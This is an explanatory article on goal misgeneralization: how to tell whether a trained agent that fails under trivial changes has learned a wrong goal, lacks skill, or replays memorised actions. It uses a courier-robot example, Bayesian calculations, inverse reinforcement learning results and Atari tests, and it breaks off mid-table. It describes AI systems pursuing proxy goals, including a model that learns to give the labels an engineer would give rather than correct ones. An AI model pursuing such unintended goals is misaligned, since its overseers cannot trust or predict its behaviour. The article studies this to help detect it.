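# What fragility under trivial changes reveals about an agent's learned goal

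## Learned goals, skills and the changes used to test them

In machine learning, goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent, placed in a situation unlike those of its training, keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. It is one possible explanation for why agents that do well in training often fail when someone changes a detail that should not matter, such as a colour, a starting position or a bystander's behaviour. The agent may have been pursuing the wrong goal all along, but it may instead have never learned the task properly, or have memorised a routine that the change disrupted. These explanations call for different repairs, and knowing only that the agent failed is not enough to choose between them.

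In this field, an agent is any program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a game-playing program, a robot's controller, or a language model that operates a computer. Its policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions, a reward function scores the results numerically, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. In imitation learning, the algorithm uses recordings of an expert instead of a reward, and adjusts the policy until it reproduces the expert's actions.

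Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a courier robot to collect parcels in offices. The training offices have different floor plans and furniture, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when it picks up the parcel and 0 otherwise. The intended goal, meaning the outcome the designers want, is for the robot to collect the parcel. Because of how the company happened to set up the training offices, the parcel always lies beside a blue door. By the end of training, the robot collects the parcel nearly every time.

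The company will now want to try the policy somewhere new. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the field that studies this step. The field aims to produce policies that cope with unseen situations and do not overfit, meaning that they do not depend on the quirks of their training environments. An unseen office with a new floor plan and a parcel beside a blue door still comes from the same distribution as the training offices. An office with the parcel on a windowsill is out of distribution, because training never produced anything like it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used a suite of arcade-style games that generates its own levels. The suite's makers test agents on new levels of the same kind, but Langosco and colleagues changed the kind of level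 because only then could they detect a wrong goal.

### Why good training results leave the goal open

The robot's excellent record fits at least two goals. "Collect the parcel" and "go to the blue door and pick up what is there" require the same movements in every training office and earn the same reward. Reaching the blue door is a proxy goal, an outcome that coincided with the intended one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Such levels provide no training signal against the proxy, so a million offices with the parcel at the blue door would do no more than one to settle which goal the robot learned.

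The two goals don't have to coincide in every training level for an agent to learn the proxy. Training usually finds a policy within some margin of the best possible one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still count as near-optimal if the share of levels in which the two goals differ is no larger than this margin, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Including a few levels with parcels on windowsills might therefore not be enough to rule out such a policy.

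*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains why an agent ends up with one goal rather than another. Two settings of a neural network's parameters can both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random values from which training starts, and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm towards certain kinds of solution. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, perhaps because it rests on simpler features, as when a large blue door is easier to spot than a small brown parcel.

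Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose that two goals have the same optimal policies under every training condition, but that somewhere outside training, pursuing one is disastrous for the other. Then a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that optimises the wrong goal in new conditions. The result does not show how likely this is, and real training methods are not indifferent; their biases could favour either the parcel or the door.

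### Skills and goals can come apart

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain the separation with a policy that has two learned parts. One part predicts what each action will lead to, the other scores the predicted outcomes, and the agent takes the actions with the best score. Better predictions would make a courier robot built this way bump into fewer desks. But if the scoring part gives high scores to blue doors, better predictions also bring the robot to the wrong place more reliably, so an engineer who treats every failure as a lack of skill could make this one worse.

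Most policies do not have separate, labelled parts for goals and skills, so the evidence usually has to come from behaviour. Shah and colleagues produced failures of both kinds in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world in a particular order, and during training a partner bot showed it the order by visiting them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill at navigating and got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully past the obstacles, but it used that skill to follow the partner. It kept collecting penalties that it could observe, and did worse than if it had done nothing.

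Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) were among the first to make this distinction explicitly, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They considered learned systems that search internally for plans that score well on some objective, and warned that such a system's capabilities might carry over to new situations while its objective did not. In their example, which resembles the courier, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red, then enters one with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It might go for the doors or for the red objects.

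Hubinger and colleagues also introduced the term behavioural objective for the goal that a system's behaviour appears to optimise, as distinct from any objective it uses in its internal computation. They acknowledged that the term is so broad that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Attributing a goal to a system is worthwhile only if the goal predicts what the system will do in cases nobody has tried.

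Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, a short note from the same project, proposed measuring robustness along two axes, capability and alignment, instead of the usual one. More robustness is not always better on this view, because a system that gets thoroughly confused in a new situation can be safer than one that competently pursues the wrong objective. Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes. In the comments, readers disputed whether the axes can be separated. If a robot plans badly, one can always describe it as planning perfectly for some peculiar goal, so one cannot separate its skill from its goal by behaviour alone. One reader answered that observers seldom have only behaviour to go on, since they can fine-tune or prompt the system and see whether the failure goes away. That answer seems right for practical purposes, and Shah and colleagues built much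 the same idea into their definition.

### Two definitions from 2022

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the best known, an agent playing the game CoinRun ran to the end of the level and mostly ignored a coin that the researchers had moved. An earlier version of their work called this "objective robustness failure", but they adopted Shah and colleagues' term "goal misgeneralization" so that the field would not have two terms for it.

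Their definition has two conditions. The reward in the test environment must be low, and the behaviour must look more like that of a goal-seeking agent than like that of a mechanism without a goal. To make the comparison they take a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did, and compute two probabilities:

- A(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over candidate reward functions R, where η(R) is the prior weight of each. This is the probability of the trajectory if something was pursuing one of those rewards.
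- D(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over fixed policies d that pursue nothing, again with prior weights.

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and A(τ) exceeds D(τ) on average. In a small grid, Langosco and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that travelled to where the target used to be was a goal-seeking agent. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random once off it, so they count a memorised route as a capability failure. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the sums become intractable in large environments.

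Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, including language models that never went through reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, by prompting or brief further training, makes it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

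The main difference is that Shah and colleagues require the agent to be able to carry out the intended goal in the test setting. Suppose the parcel is on a high shelf that the robot's arm could not reach with any amount of tuning, and the robot drives to the blue door. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization because the reward is low and the drive is purposeful. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, since the robot could not have collected the parcel whatever goal it was pursuing. The stricter rule is better for weighing evidence because it doesn't treat the uncollected parcel as a clue about the robot's goal, although the drive to the door is still some evidence of it.

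Definitions have varied since. Under the 2026 definition by Friedl and colleagues, the agent must be optimal for some other goal in the new conditions and very poor at the intended one, whether or not it could have achieved the intended one. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more loosely, as a system learning a goal consistent with its training data but generalising incorrectly to new data. Because this definition doesn't require the system to remain competent, it loses the contrast that the term was meant to mark.

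Neither 2022 definition covers a faulty reward. If the company had rewarded its robot for reaching the blue door, the robot would be doing what the reward encouraged, and the mistake would be the company's. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification.

### Three changes to the courier's office

The company can alter a test office in three ways that bear on what the robot learned. The first is to repaint the walls, an irrelevant change because it alters neither what the intended goal requires nor how hard the goal is to reach. If the robot now fails, its policy depended on something irrelevant to the task, but we can't tell from the failure whether that dependence lies in the robot's goal or in its perception. Langosco and colleagues, in slides on their work, use a change of image contrast in CoinRun to illustrate a capability failure. If the robot succeeds, we still can't tell which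 goal it learned, because the parcel still lies beside the blue door and a robot seeking either one would make the same trip.

Moving the parcel away from the door is a decoupling test, which separates the intended goal from the suspected proxy so that the robot cannot pursue both. The parcel has to be in plain view and within reach. Otherwise, a robot whose goal is the parcel might sensibly look first beside the blue door, where parcels have always been.

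The company can also remove the parcel. After target removal, no behaviour can earn the reward, so the score is useless and the company has to look at what the robot does. If the robot drives to the blue door and closes its gripper on nothing, its routine does not depend on a parcel being there.

### Four readings of a failure

When the robot comes back without the parcel, the company has to distinguish between four possible explanations. The robot may have the wrong goal. It may lack a skill that the new office requires. It may be engaged in replay, which means repeating a memorised sequence of actions regardless of where the target is or whether it exists. Or its policy may contain several goals, and which one controls its behaviour depends on the circumstances. The table shows what we would typically expect to see under each explanation.

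| Reading | Walls repainted | Parcel moved, in plain view | Parcel removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal (the blue door) | Collects the parcel | Drives to the door | Drives to the door |
| Missing skill | May get lost or stall | Makes for the parcel but fails to reach or grip it | Searches, perhaps clumsily |
| Replay | Collects the parcel in an office it has memorised | Drives the old route and grips at the old spot | Does exactly the same |
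| Several goals | Collects the parcel | Goes sometimes to the parcel, sometimes to the door | Often drives to the door |

Wrong goal and replay are hard to separate here, because both bring the robot to the blue door with or without a parcel. A different change, such as moving the starting point, could separate them. In Langosco and colleagues' grid, the policy that had memorised a route got stuck when the start moved, whereas a robot that has the door as its goal should find a new way there. Langosco and colleagues class replay as a capability failure, but it deserves its own row because a replaying robot may steer and grip perfectly well, and the only goal one could ascribe to it is the kind one could ascribe to a bottle cap. They also note that reinforcement learning tends to memorise simple action sequences when the training environment is not diverse enough, so a company that trained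 its robot in only a handful of offices should suspect replay early.

People tend to ask what *the* goal of an agent is, so they can easily overlook the possibility that it has several. Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting and accept that an agent therefore has no unique goal for its behaviour to reveal. Recent evidence also supports the reading with several goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, over 276 different pairings, and recorded which it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking. Yet after the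 second stage of training, agents were still partly drawn to features of the object from the first stage, even when the second object did not share them. These were toy mazes, and the agents showed graded preferences rather than a clean switch from one goal to another. Still, a courier that the company first trained to find doors and later retrained to find parcels could plausibly keep something of both goals, and a single trip to the blue door would not reveal how much.

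## What a drop in performance can and cannot show

A failed test supports an explanation only if the failure was more likely under that explanation than under its rivals. Suppose the courier robot's success rate drops after someone repaints the walls. If a robot with the wrong goal and a robot with poor vision were about equally likely to show such a drop, the company has learned almost nothing about which kind it has built, however large the drop.

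Bayes' rule puts this into numbers. If H is an explanation and E is what the company observed, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Here the prior, P(H), is the probability of the explanation before the test, and the likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the observation if the explanation is true. P(E) is the same for every explanation, so it cancels out when the company compares two of them. Only the ratio of their likelihoods changes the odds between them. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 40 turns even odds into 40 to 1.

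### The courier in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The company considers three explanations and gives each a prior:

- The robot has the intended goal but imperfect skill (0.5).
- It has the proxy goal of reaching the blue door (0.3).
- It replays memorised movements (0.2).

To keep the arithmetic short, the company leaves out the possibility that the policy contains several goals, which amounts to giving that possibility a prior of zero.

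The company repaints the walls, and the robot's success rate falls from nearly every trip to about half. The company puts the probability of such a fall at 0.30 for a robot whose goal is to collect the parcel but whose skill is imperfect, because its vision may depend on the old colours. The probability is 0.35 for a robot whose goal is to reach the blue door, since new paint could also make the door harder to pick out. It is 0.95 for a robot that replays memorised movements, assuming it has memorised one route per office and recognises each office by its walls. A robot that repeated its movements without looking would still collect the parcel in a memorised office after the repainting.

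Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.150, 0.105 and 0.190. Dividing each by their sum, 0.445, gives new probabilities of about 0.34, 0.24 and 0.43.

Next the company restores the old paint and moves both the parcel and the robot's starting point, leaving the parcel in plain view. The robot drives smoothly to the blue door. A robot that was pursuing the parcel and could steer this well would be unlikely to ignore it, so the likelihood of this behaviour under the intended goal is 0.02. Under the proxy goal it is 0.85. Under replay it is 0.10, because a memorised route started from a new place would normally end somewhere else.

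| | Intended goal, imperfect skill | Proxy goal (blue door) | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the fall in success | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Probability after repainting | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Likelihood of the smooth drive to the door | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Probability after both tests | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The fall in success did little to distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. It was only 1.2 times as likely under the proxy goal as under the intended goal, whereas the drive to the door was more than 42 times as likely. The fall even made the proxy goal less probable than before, because it was much more likely under replay. If the company had skipped the repainting, the drive alone would have raised the probability of the proxy goal to 0.89.

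Repainting was still a good test for this kind of replay. If the robot had kept succeeding, the likelihoods would have been 0.70 and 0.65 under the two goals and 0.05 under replay, and the probability of replay would have dropped from 0.20 to about 0.02. The odds between the two goals would again have hardly changed, so repainting is a poor way to tell them apart.

The conclusion also depends on what the company records. Suppose it had logged only scores, so that it knew only that the robot came back from the second test without the parcel. Reasonable likelihoods for that result might be 0.40, 0.98 and 0.98, which would make the final probabilities 0.17, 0.29 and 0.53. Replay would then be the leading explanation, whereas the same trip points to the proxy goal when the destination is recorded. In the CoinRun experiment, too, the evidence for a wrong goal was that the agent ran on to the end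 of the level, and its low score alone would have been much weaker evidence.

Multiplying the likelihoods of the two tests assumes that the results are independent given the explanation. For example, if the robot's goal is the parcel, we assume that its trouble with repainted walls doesn't change the probability that it will overlook a parcel in plain view. This could easily be false, since one faulty camera might cause both failures. The company would then have to raise the likelihood of the drive under the intended goal, say from 0.02 to 0.20, which would lower the final probability of the proxy goal from 0.80 to 0.65. For the same reason, ten trips with the same faulty camera are closer to one observation than to ten.

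### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization using a formal version of this comparison. They took the method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), whose paper *Agents and Devices* starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by their beliefs and goals. We could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newtonian physics predicts the path more easily. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. A network trained to play the board game go is easier to describe by its goal, because the mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

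Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it optimises. The observer computes the two sums from Langosco and colleagues' definition, A(τ) over candidate goals (the agent mixture) and D(τ) over candidate devices (the device mixture). If agent and device start at even odds, then

P(agent | τ) = A(τ) / (A(τ) + D(τ))

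Their test case was an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. For the agent mixture, they treated each balloon as a possible goal and calculated the best moves towards it from every square. They assumed that an agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and averaged over all values of ε because an observer doesn't know how often the agent errs. The devices choose each move based only on the cell in front of them and their own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 situations, and so 4²⁴ possible fixed rules, but the average over these rules has a simple formula.

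The results are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means the explanation made the behaviour more probable, by a factor of about 2.7 per point. An object that ran in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent, so the device explanation fit much better. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away scored 83.5 as a device and 72.0 as an agent. The method thus detected a goal behind fairly clumsy behaviour, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

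In one of their trajectories, the object headed for the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one before getting there. When they assumed that an agent has one fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1, far worse than the device explanation's 64.5. When they allowed an agent to switch goals occasionally, its score improved to 30.3. An observer who considered only fixed goals would have concluded that the object had no goal.

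Langosco and colleagues applied the method to a 20-by-20 grid, treating every accessible square as a possible goal and leaving out goal switching. They scripted four kinds of trajectory instead of training policies, so that they knew the right answer for each.

| Trajectory | Score as agent | Score as device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the target, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
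| Goes to the target's old position after the target has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The scores of 14.1 and 30 mean that the trips to the old position were millions of times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. For the capability failure, the odds favour a device by only about 14 to 1. Its device score of 69 is roughly what random guessing would give, since fifty moves picked at random from four directions have a negative log-likelihood of 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69. Neither explanation predicted the behaviour well.

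The policy that always finds the target and the policy that goes to the wrong place both count as agents with probability 0.9999. Comparing A with D therefore shows whether a system seems to have some goal, but not which one. To identify the goal, Langosco and colleagues apply Bayes' rule again, this time across the candidate goals, so that a goal becomes more probable the better it predicts the trajectory. In the courier example, the robot's destination distinguishes the candidate goals.

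The method is less reliable at detecting replay. From the usual starting point, replaying a route and seeking the door produce the same path and score. Moving the start separates them in Langosco and colleagues' grid because the researchers scripted the replaying policy to wander at random once off its route. A courier that instead repeated its old movements from the new start might fit neither mixture well. It would not be heading for a fixed place, and the devices in the grid store only their last move, so they can't reproduce a long sequence. Orseau and colleagues let the observer choose any class of devices, and an observer who suspects replay should include devices that can replay a route.

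### Why the calculation does not scale

To compute the agent mixture, the observer has to know how an agent with each candidate goal would behave. In a grid of at most 400 squares, this means calculating the best moves for at most 400 goals. A robot that sees through a camera can face far too many situations for the observer to calculate the best action in each. The number of candidate goals can also grow, up to 2⁴⁰⁰ in the same grid if a goal could be any set of squares instead of a single square.

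Langosco and colleagues mention the alternative of training an agent on each candidate reward and recording its trajectories. Each of their training runs on the arcade-style games took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so a thousand candidate rewards would take about 30,000 hours. Even that would not be enough, because they need the probability that training on a given reward would lead to a particular trajectory, which depends on every way the training might have turned out. They consider this intractable in practice.

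The choice of devices is also a problem. An observer could in principle include every computer program as a possible device and give shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs are planners, so the observer could describe any agent as a device by adding a planner of fixed length to its goal. The device explanation would then never be worse than the agent explanation by more than the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs as well. They accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions and present their definition of agency as relative.

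For most real systems, the company has to do roughly what it did with the courier, which is to write down a few explanations, estimate how likely the behaviour would be under each, and check how much the conclusion depends on those estimates. It could improve the estimates by training a few robots with known goals and running the same test on them.

### Different goals, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Its central difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and more data does not always resolve this. Amin and Singh (2016) separated two sources of this difficulty in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

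One kind of ambiguity in inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour is called representational unidentifiability. If we double all of an agent's rewards, or add the same amount to each, its best behaviour stays the same in every possible environment. A reward function that gives the same reward everywhere also fits any behaviour, because an agent that is indifferent to everything has no reason to act differently. The rescaling is harmless because it doesn't change what the agent prefers, and we can usually dismiss complete indifference as implausible.

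Experimental unidentifiability matters more for testing. It arises when two reward functions fit everything the agent has done so far but would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. x may be the only square with a reward, or another square, y, may have a smaller reward, so that the agent goes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both produce the same movements in that maze, so watching the agent there for longer would not distinguish them.

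Rearranging the walls does help. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. If a reward loses 20% of its value with each step of delay, as in Amin and Singh's later experiments, then y is worth more than 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of x. A maze in which the agent still chose x would give an upper limit on y's relative value.

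Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise in the same way, when an agent doesn't meet situations that distinguish the two goals until after training. Friedl and colleagues use the term goal-environment ambiguity for the condition that two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, which their impossibility result assumes. Their example is a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's judgements. If the engineer makes no mistakes in the training data, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" fit the data equally well. The two goals call for different labels only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

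Repainting the walls does not resolve this ambiguity, which is why it barely helped to distinguish the two goals in the worked example. The small difference between 0.30 and 0.35 came from the robot's imperfect vision, which a definition in terms of optimal policies does not account for.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

An agent acts on its beliefs as well as its goals, and its past behaviour may not be enough to identify either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an agent in new conditions. They start with assumptions that make prediction easier: the observer knows the agent's goal, the agent always takes the action it expects to serve that goal best, and its beliefs about what each action does in the training environment are accurate.

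Even then, prediction can fail. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. It has learned from a population in which 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, and it will now treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Two models of the disease fit the training data perfectly, including the results of each treatment. In one, A would succeed for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the other, A would succeed for 40% and B for 80%. Both fit because 60% of the training patients never had that blood pressure, and the data don't show how they would respond if a drug produced it. The AI could believe either model, so the observer can't tell from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

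They prove exactly when an observer can rule an action out after a change of this kind. In the example, the smallest advantage of A over B that is compatible with the data is

P(level present and A succeeds) + P(level present and B fails) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

where both probabilities come from the training population. If the result were positive, A would have to be better in every model that the AI might believe, and the observer could rule out B. The corresponding figure for B over A is −0.8, so the observer can rule out neither. The sum can exceed 1 only if the level was present in more than half of the training population. Roughly speaking, a tester can predict more about conditions that were already common in training.

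Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities, and so can knowing what kinds of patients it will meet in a new hospital. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, and not how, past behaviour rules out no action.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the goal. If the AI has learned a proxy goal and the observer can assume nothing about how it relates to the intended one, prediction is again impossible. Assuming some connection makes limited predictions possible. Suppose that when a treatment succeeds by the intended measure, it also succeeds by the AI's own measure at least 90% of the time. The two worst-case figures are then −0.64 and −0.82, on a scale where −1 means the observer knows nothing. Friedl and colleagues object that this covers only proxies that stay correlated with the intended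 goal when conditions change. Bellot and colleagues describe their requirement as weaker, since they don't need to know how the two goals relate in the new conditions and their bounds allow for that uncertainty.

The same problem arises when we reason backwards from behaviour to goals. Suppose the robot wants the parcel, but doesn't recognise a parcel on a windowsill and believes the real one must be beside the blue door. It would drive smoothly to the door, just like a robot whose goal was the door. The likelihood of 0.02 in the worked example depends on this mistake being rare, and keeping the parcel in plain view makes it rarer only if the robot can recognise a parcel in an unusual place. This is one reason some researchers try to decode an agent's beliefs from its internal activations.

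### Unknown rationality

Amin and Singh, like Bellot and colleagues, assume that the agent is good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Their subject is human preferences, but the proof uses nothing specific to humans.

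For the courier, this means that at least three descriptions fit a robot that drives to the blue door. The robot might value every step of the drive and choose each step well. It might hate every step and always choose what it hates most. Or it might value nothing and have a planner that produces this drive. Watching it in more offices doesn't show which description is right, because all three can be written to cover its behaviour in every office. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows everything about the person's behaviour, and the problem remains.

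They argue that choosing the simplest description doesn't solve the problem either. Each of the three descriptions needs little more than a record of the behaviour and a line or two of code, so it is about as short as any description could be. They expect a realistic account, with a sensible goal and a particular set of weaknesses, to be longer because it also contains information about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. And for any realistic account, there is another of nearly the same length with both the reward function and the planner reversed.

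This is a serious objection to any claim to have inferred a goal from behaviour alone. It's less serious for the company, which also knows that training rewarded successful trips. A planner that systematically works against its own goal would be a strange product of that training. The company can also check the robot's skill separately, for example with the brief further training in Shah and colleagues' definition. These are assumptions about how the robot came to act as it does, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation cannot replace them.

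### Assumptions that would identify a goal

With strong enough assumptions, designed experiments can identify a goal almost completely. Amin and Singh prove this for an experimenter who can decide what every action does in every state. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until only the best and worst states remain. Then, for each other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the experimenter learns how much that state is worth. Each round halves the remaining possibilities, so about 25 environments are enough for 400 states and a precision of one hundredth.

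Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need fewer environments because they assume a different kind of agent. Theirs chooses every action some of the time and better actions more often, so the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. One environment still isn't enough. If π(a | s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, then every reward function of the form

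f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

fits its behaviour, where λ measures how random the agent is, γ is how much it discounts the future, s′ is the next state, and v is any function of the state at all. In this formula, v(s) is the total value that the agent expects from state s onwards. An observer can't tell whether the agent likes an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads. With 400 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 1,600 unknown values and the behaviour settles 1,200 of them, leaving 400 free. But if the observer also sees the agent in a second environment that is different enough, or with a different discount rate, only a constant remains unknown.

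These results depend on conditions that a tester would have to defend for a real agent:

- **The agent's errors follow a known pattern.** Amin and Singh assume that it makes none, and Cao and colleagues that it errs at random to a known degree. A robot that gets lost in repainted offices fits neither description well.
- **The agent understands the test environment.** If it has false beliefs about what its actions do there, its choices reflect those beliefs as well as its goal.
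- **Its goal stays the same from one test to the next.** An agent may value several things at once, as with x and y, but it must not value them differently in different offices. The mixed preferences that Brown and Young found are compatible with this only if the mixture is stable.
- **The experimenter's description of the environment contains the real goal.** If the robot seeks a shade of blue and the experimenter lists only the robot's positions, no reward function on the list will be right.
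- **The experimenter can create environments that separate the candidate goals.** A company can move parcels and walls, but it can't make an action carry the robot instantly across the building.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with a limited set of environments, which is closer to the company's position. Their algorithm estimates the reward function from a few demonstrations, then picks the environment that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. They prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward function that none of the available environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it. They assume a small, fully described environment and an expert who acts optimally apart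 from a known degree of randomness, but they show that moderate departures from optimality add only a proportionate error.

One experiment used 100 randomly generated mazes with three possible goals. An algorithm that actively chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes, in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered evenly in all directions, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. The company can likewise learn from removing the target in the courier's office, even though the robot cannot pass that test.

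The company also doesn't need to recover the robot's whole reward function to judge whether the robot values the parcel or the door more. It needs one office where the two lie in different directions, evidence that the robot can recognise and reach both, and some reason to think that a robot able to do so would usually go to the one it values more.

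## Choosing a change that should not matter

If the company moves the parcel to a higher shelf, dims the lights and puts a flight of stairs in the way, even a robot with the right goal may fail to fetch the parcel. To learn about an agent's goal from a failure, a tester should choose a change that does not make the task harder. Researchers have applied this principle to robots and to language-model agents in small grids, but the largest body of evidence comes from arcade games.

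### An early test in Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the standard game with A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning algorithm, and raised the paddle by a few pixels after training. The agent averaged 0.6 points per episode, or 11.1 if it also received labels for the objects on the screen. The researchers' own system, which learns causal rules and uses them to plan, averaged 41.4 with the raised paddle and 36.3 in the standard game.

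Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had not learned how its actions control the paddle or how the paddle controls the ball. Their results don't quite establish this, because they did not report how well A3C played the standard game, so we can't tell how much of its low score came from raising the paddle. The scores also varied widely, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 20. But their own system did at least as well after the change as before, which suggests that raising the paddle had not made the game much harder.

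### Editing a game while it runs

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of modified Atari games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) expanded it to more than 224 variations of 33 games for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers' software modifies a game by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory while the game runs.

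In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to 0 turns every car black. Other games are harder to modify. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but the game rewrites cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect. *JAXtari* (2026) describes a newer Atari environment that is easier to modify.

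Three of the variations show what the researchers had in mind:

- In Pong, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, the software resets the opponent's paddle to its previous height. The opponent moves again after the agent hits the ball.
- In Freeway, all the cars stand still, which should make crossing trivial.
- In Space Invaders, the shields that protect the player move one or three pixels to the right, which people often don't notice. Agents typically see the 160-pixel-wide screen shrunk to 84 pixels, so for them a shift of one pixel is only about half a pixel.

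Blüml and colleagues call a variation a simplification if people's scores stay the same or improve. They chose simplifications because an agent that fails in a harder game may just be bad at adapting to the extra difficulty.

### How agents and people coped

The researchers tested six agents that play from the screen image. Four (DQN, MDQN, C51 and i-DQN) estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, while PPO and IMPALA directly learn the probability of taking each action. All six had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. The table gives their scores before and after the three changes, along with scores for people and for a player that presses buttons at random. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21, and a Freeway score is the number of crossings.

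| Player | Pong, opponent stops | Freeway, cars stopped | Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 → −15 | 27 → 0 | 4,173 → 475 |
| MDQN | 20 → −16 | 34 → 0 | 6,183 → 820 |
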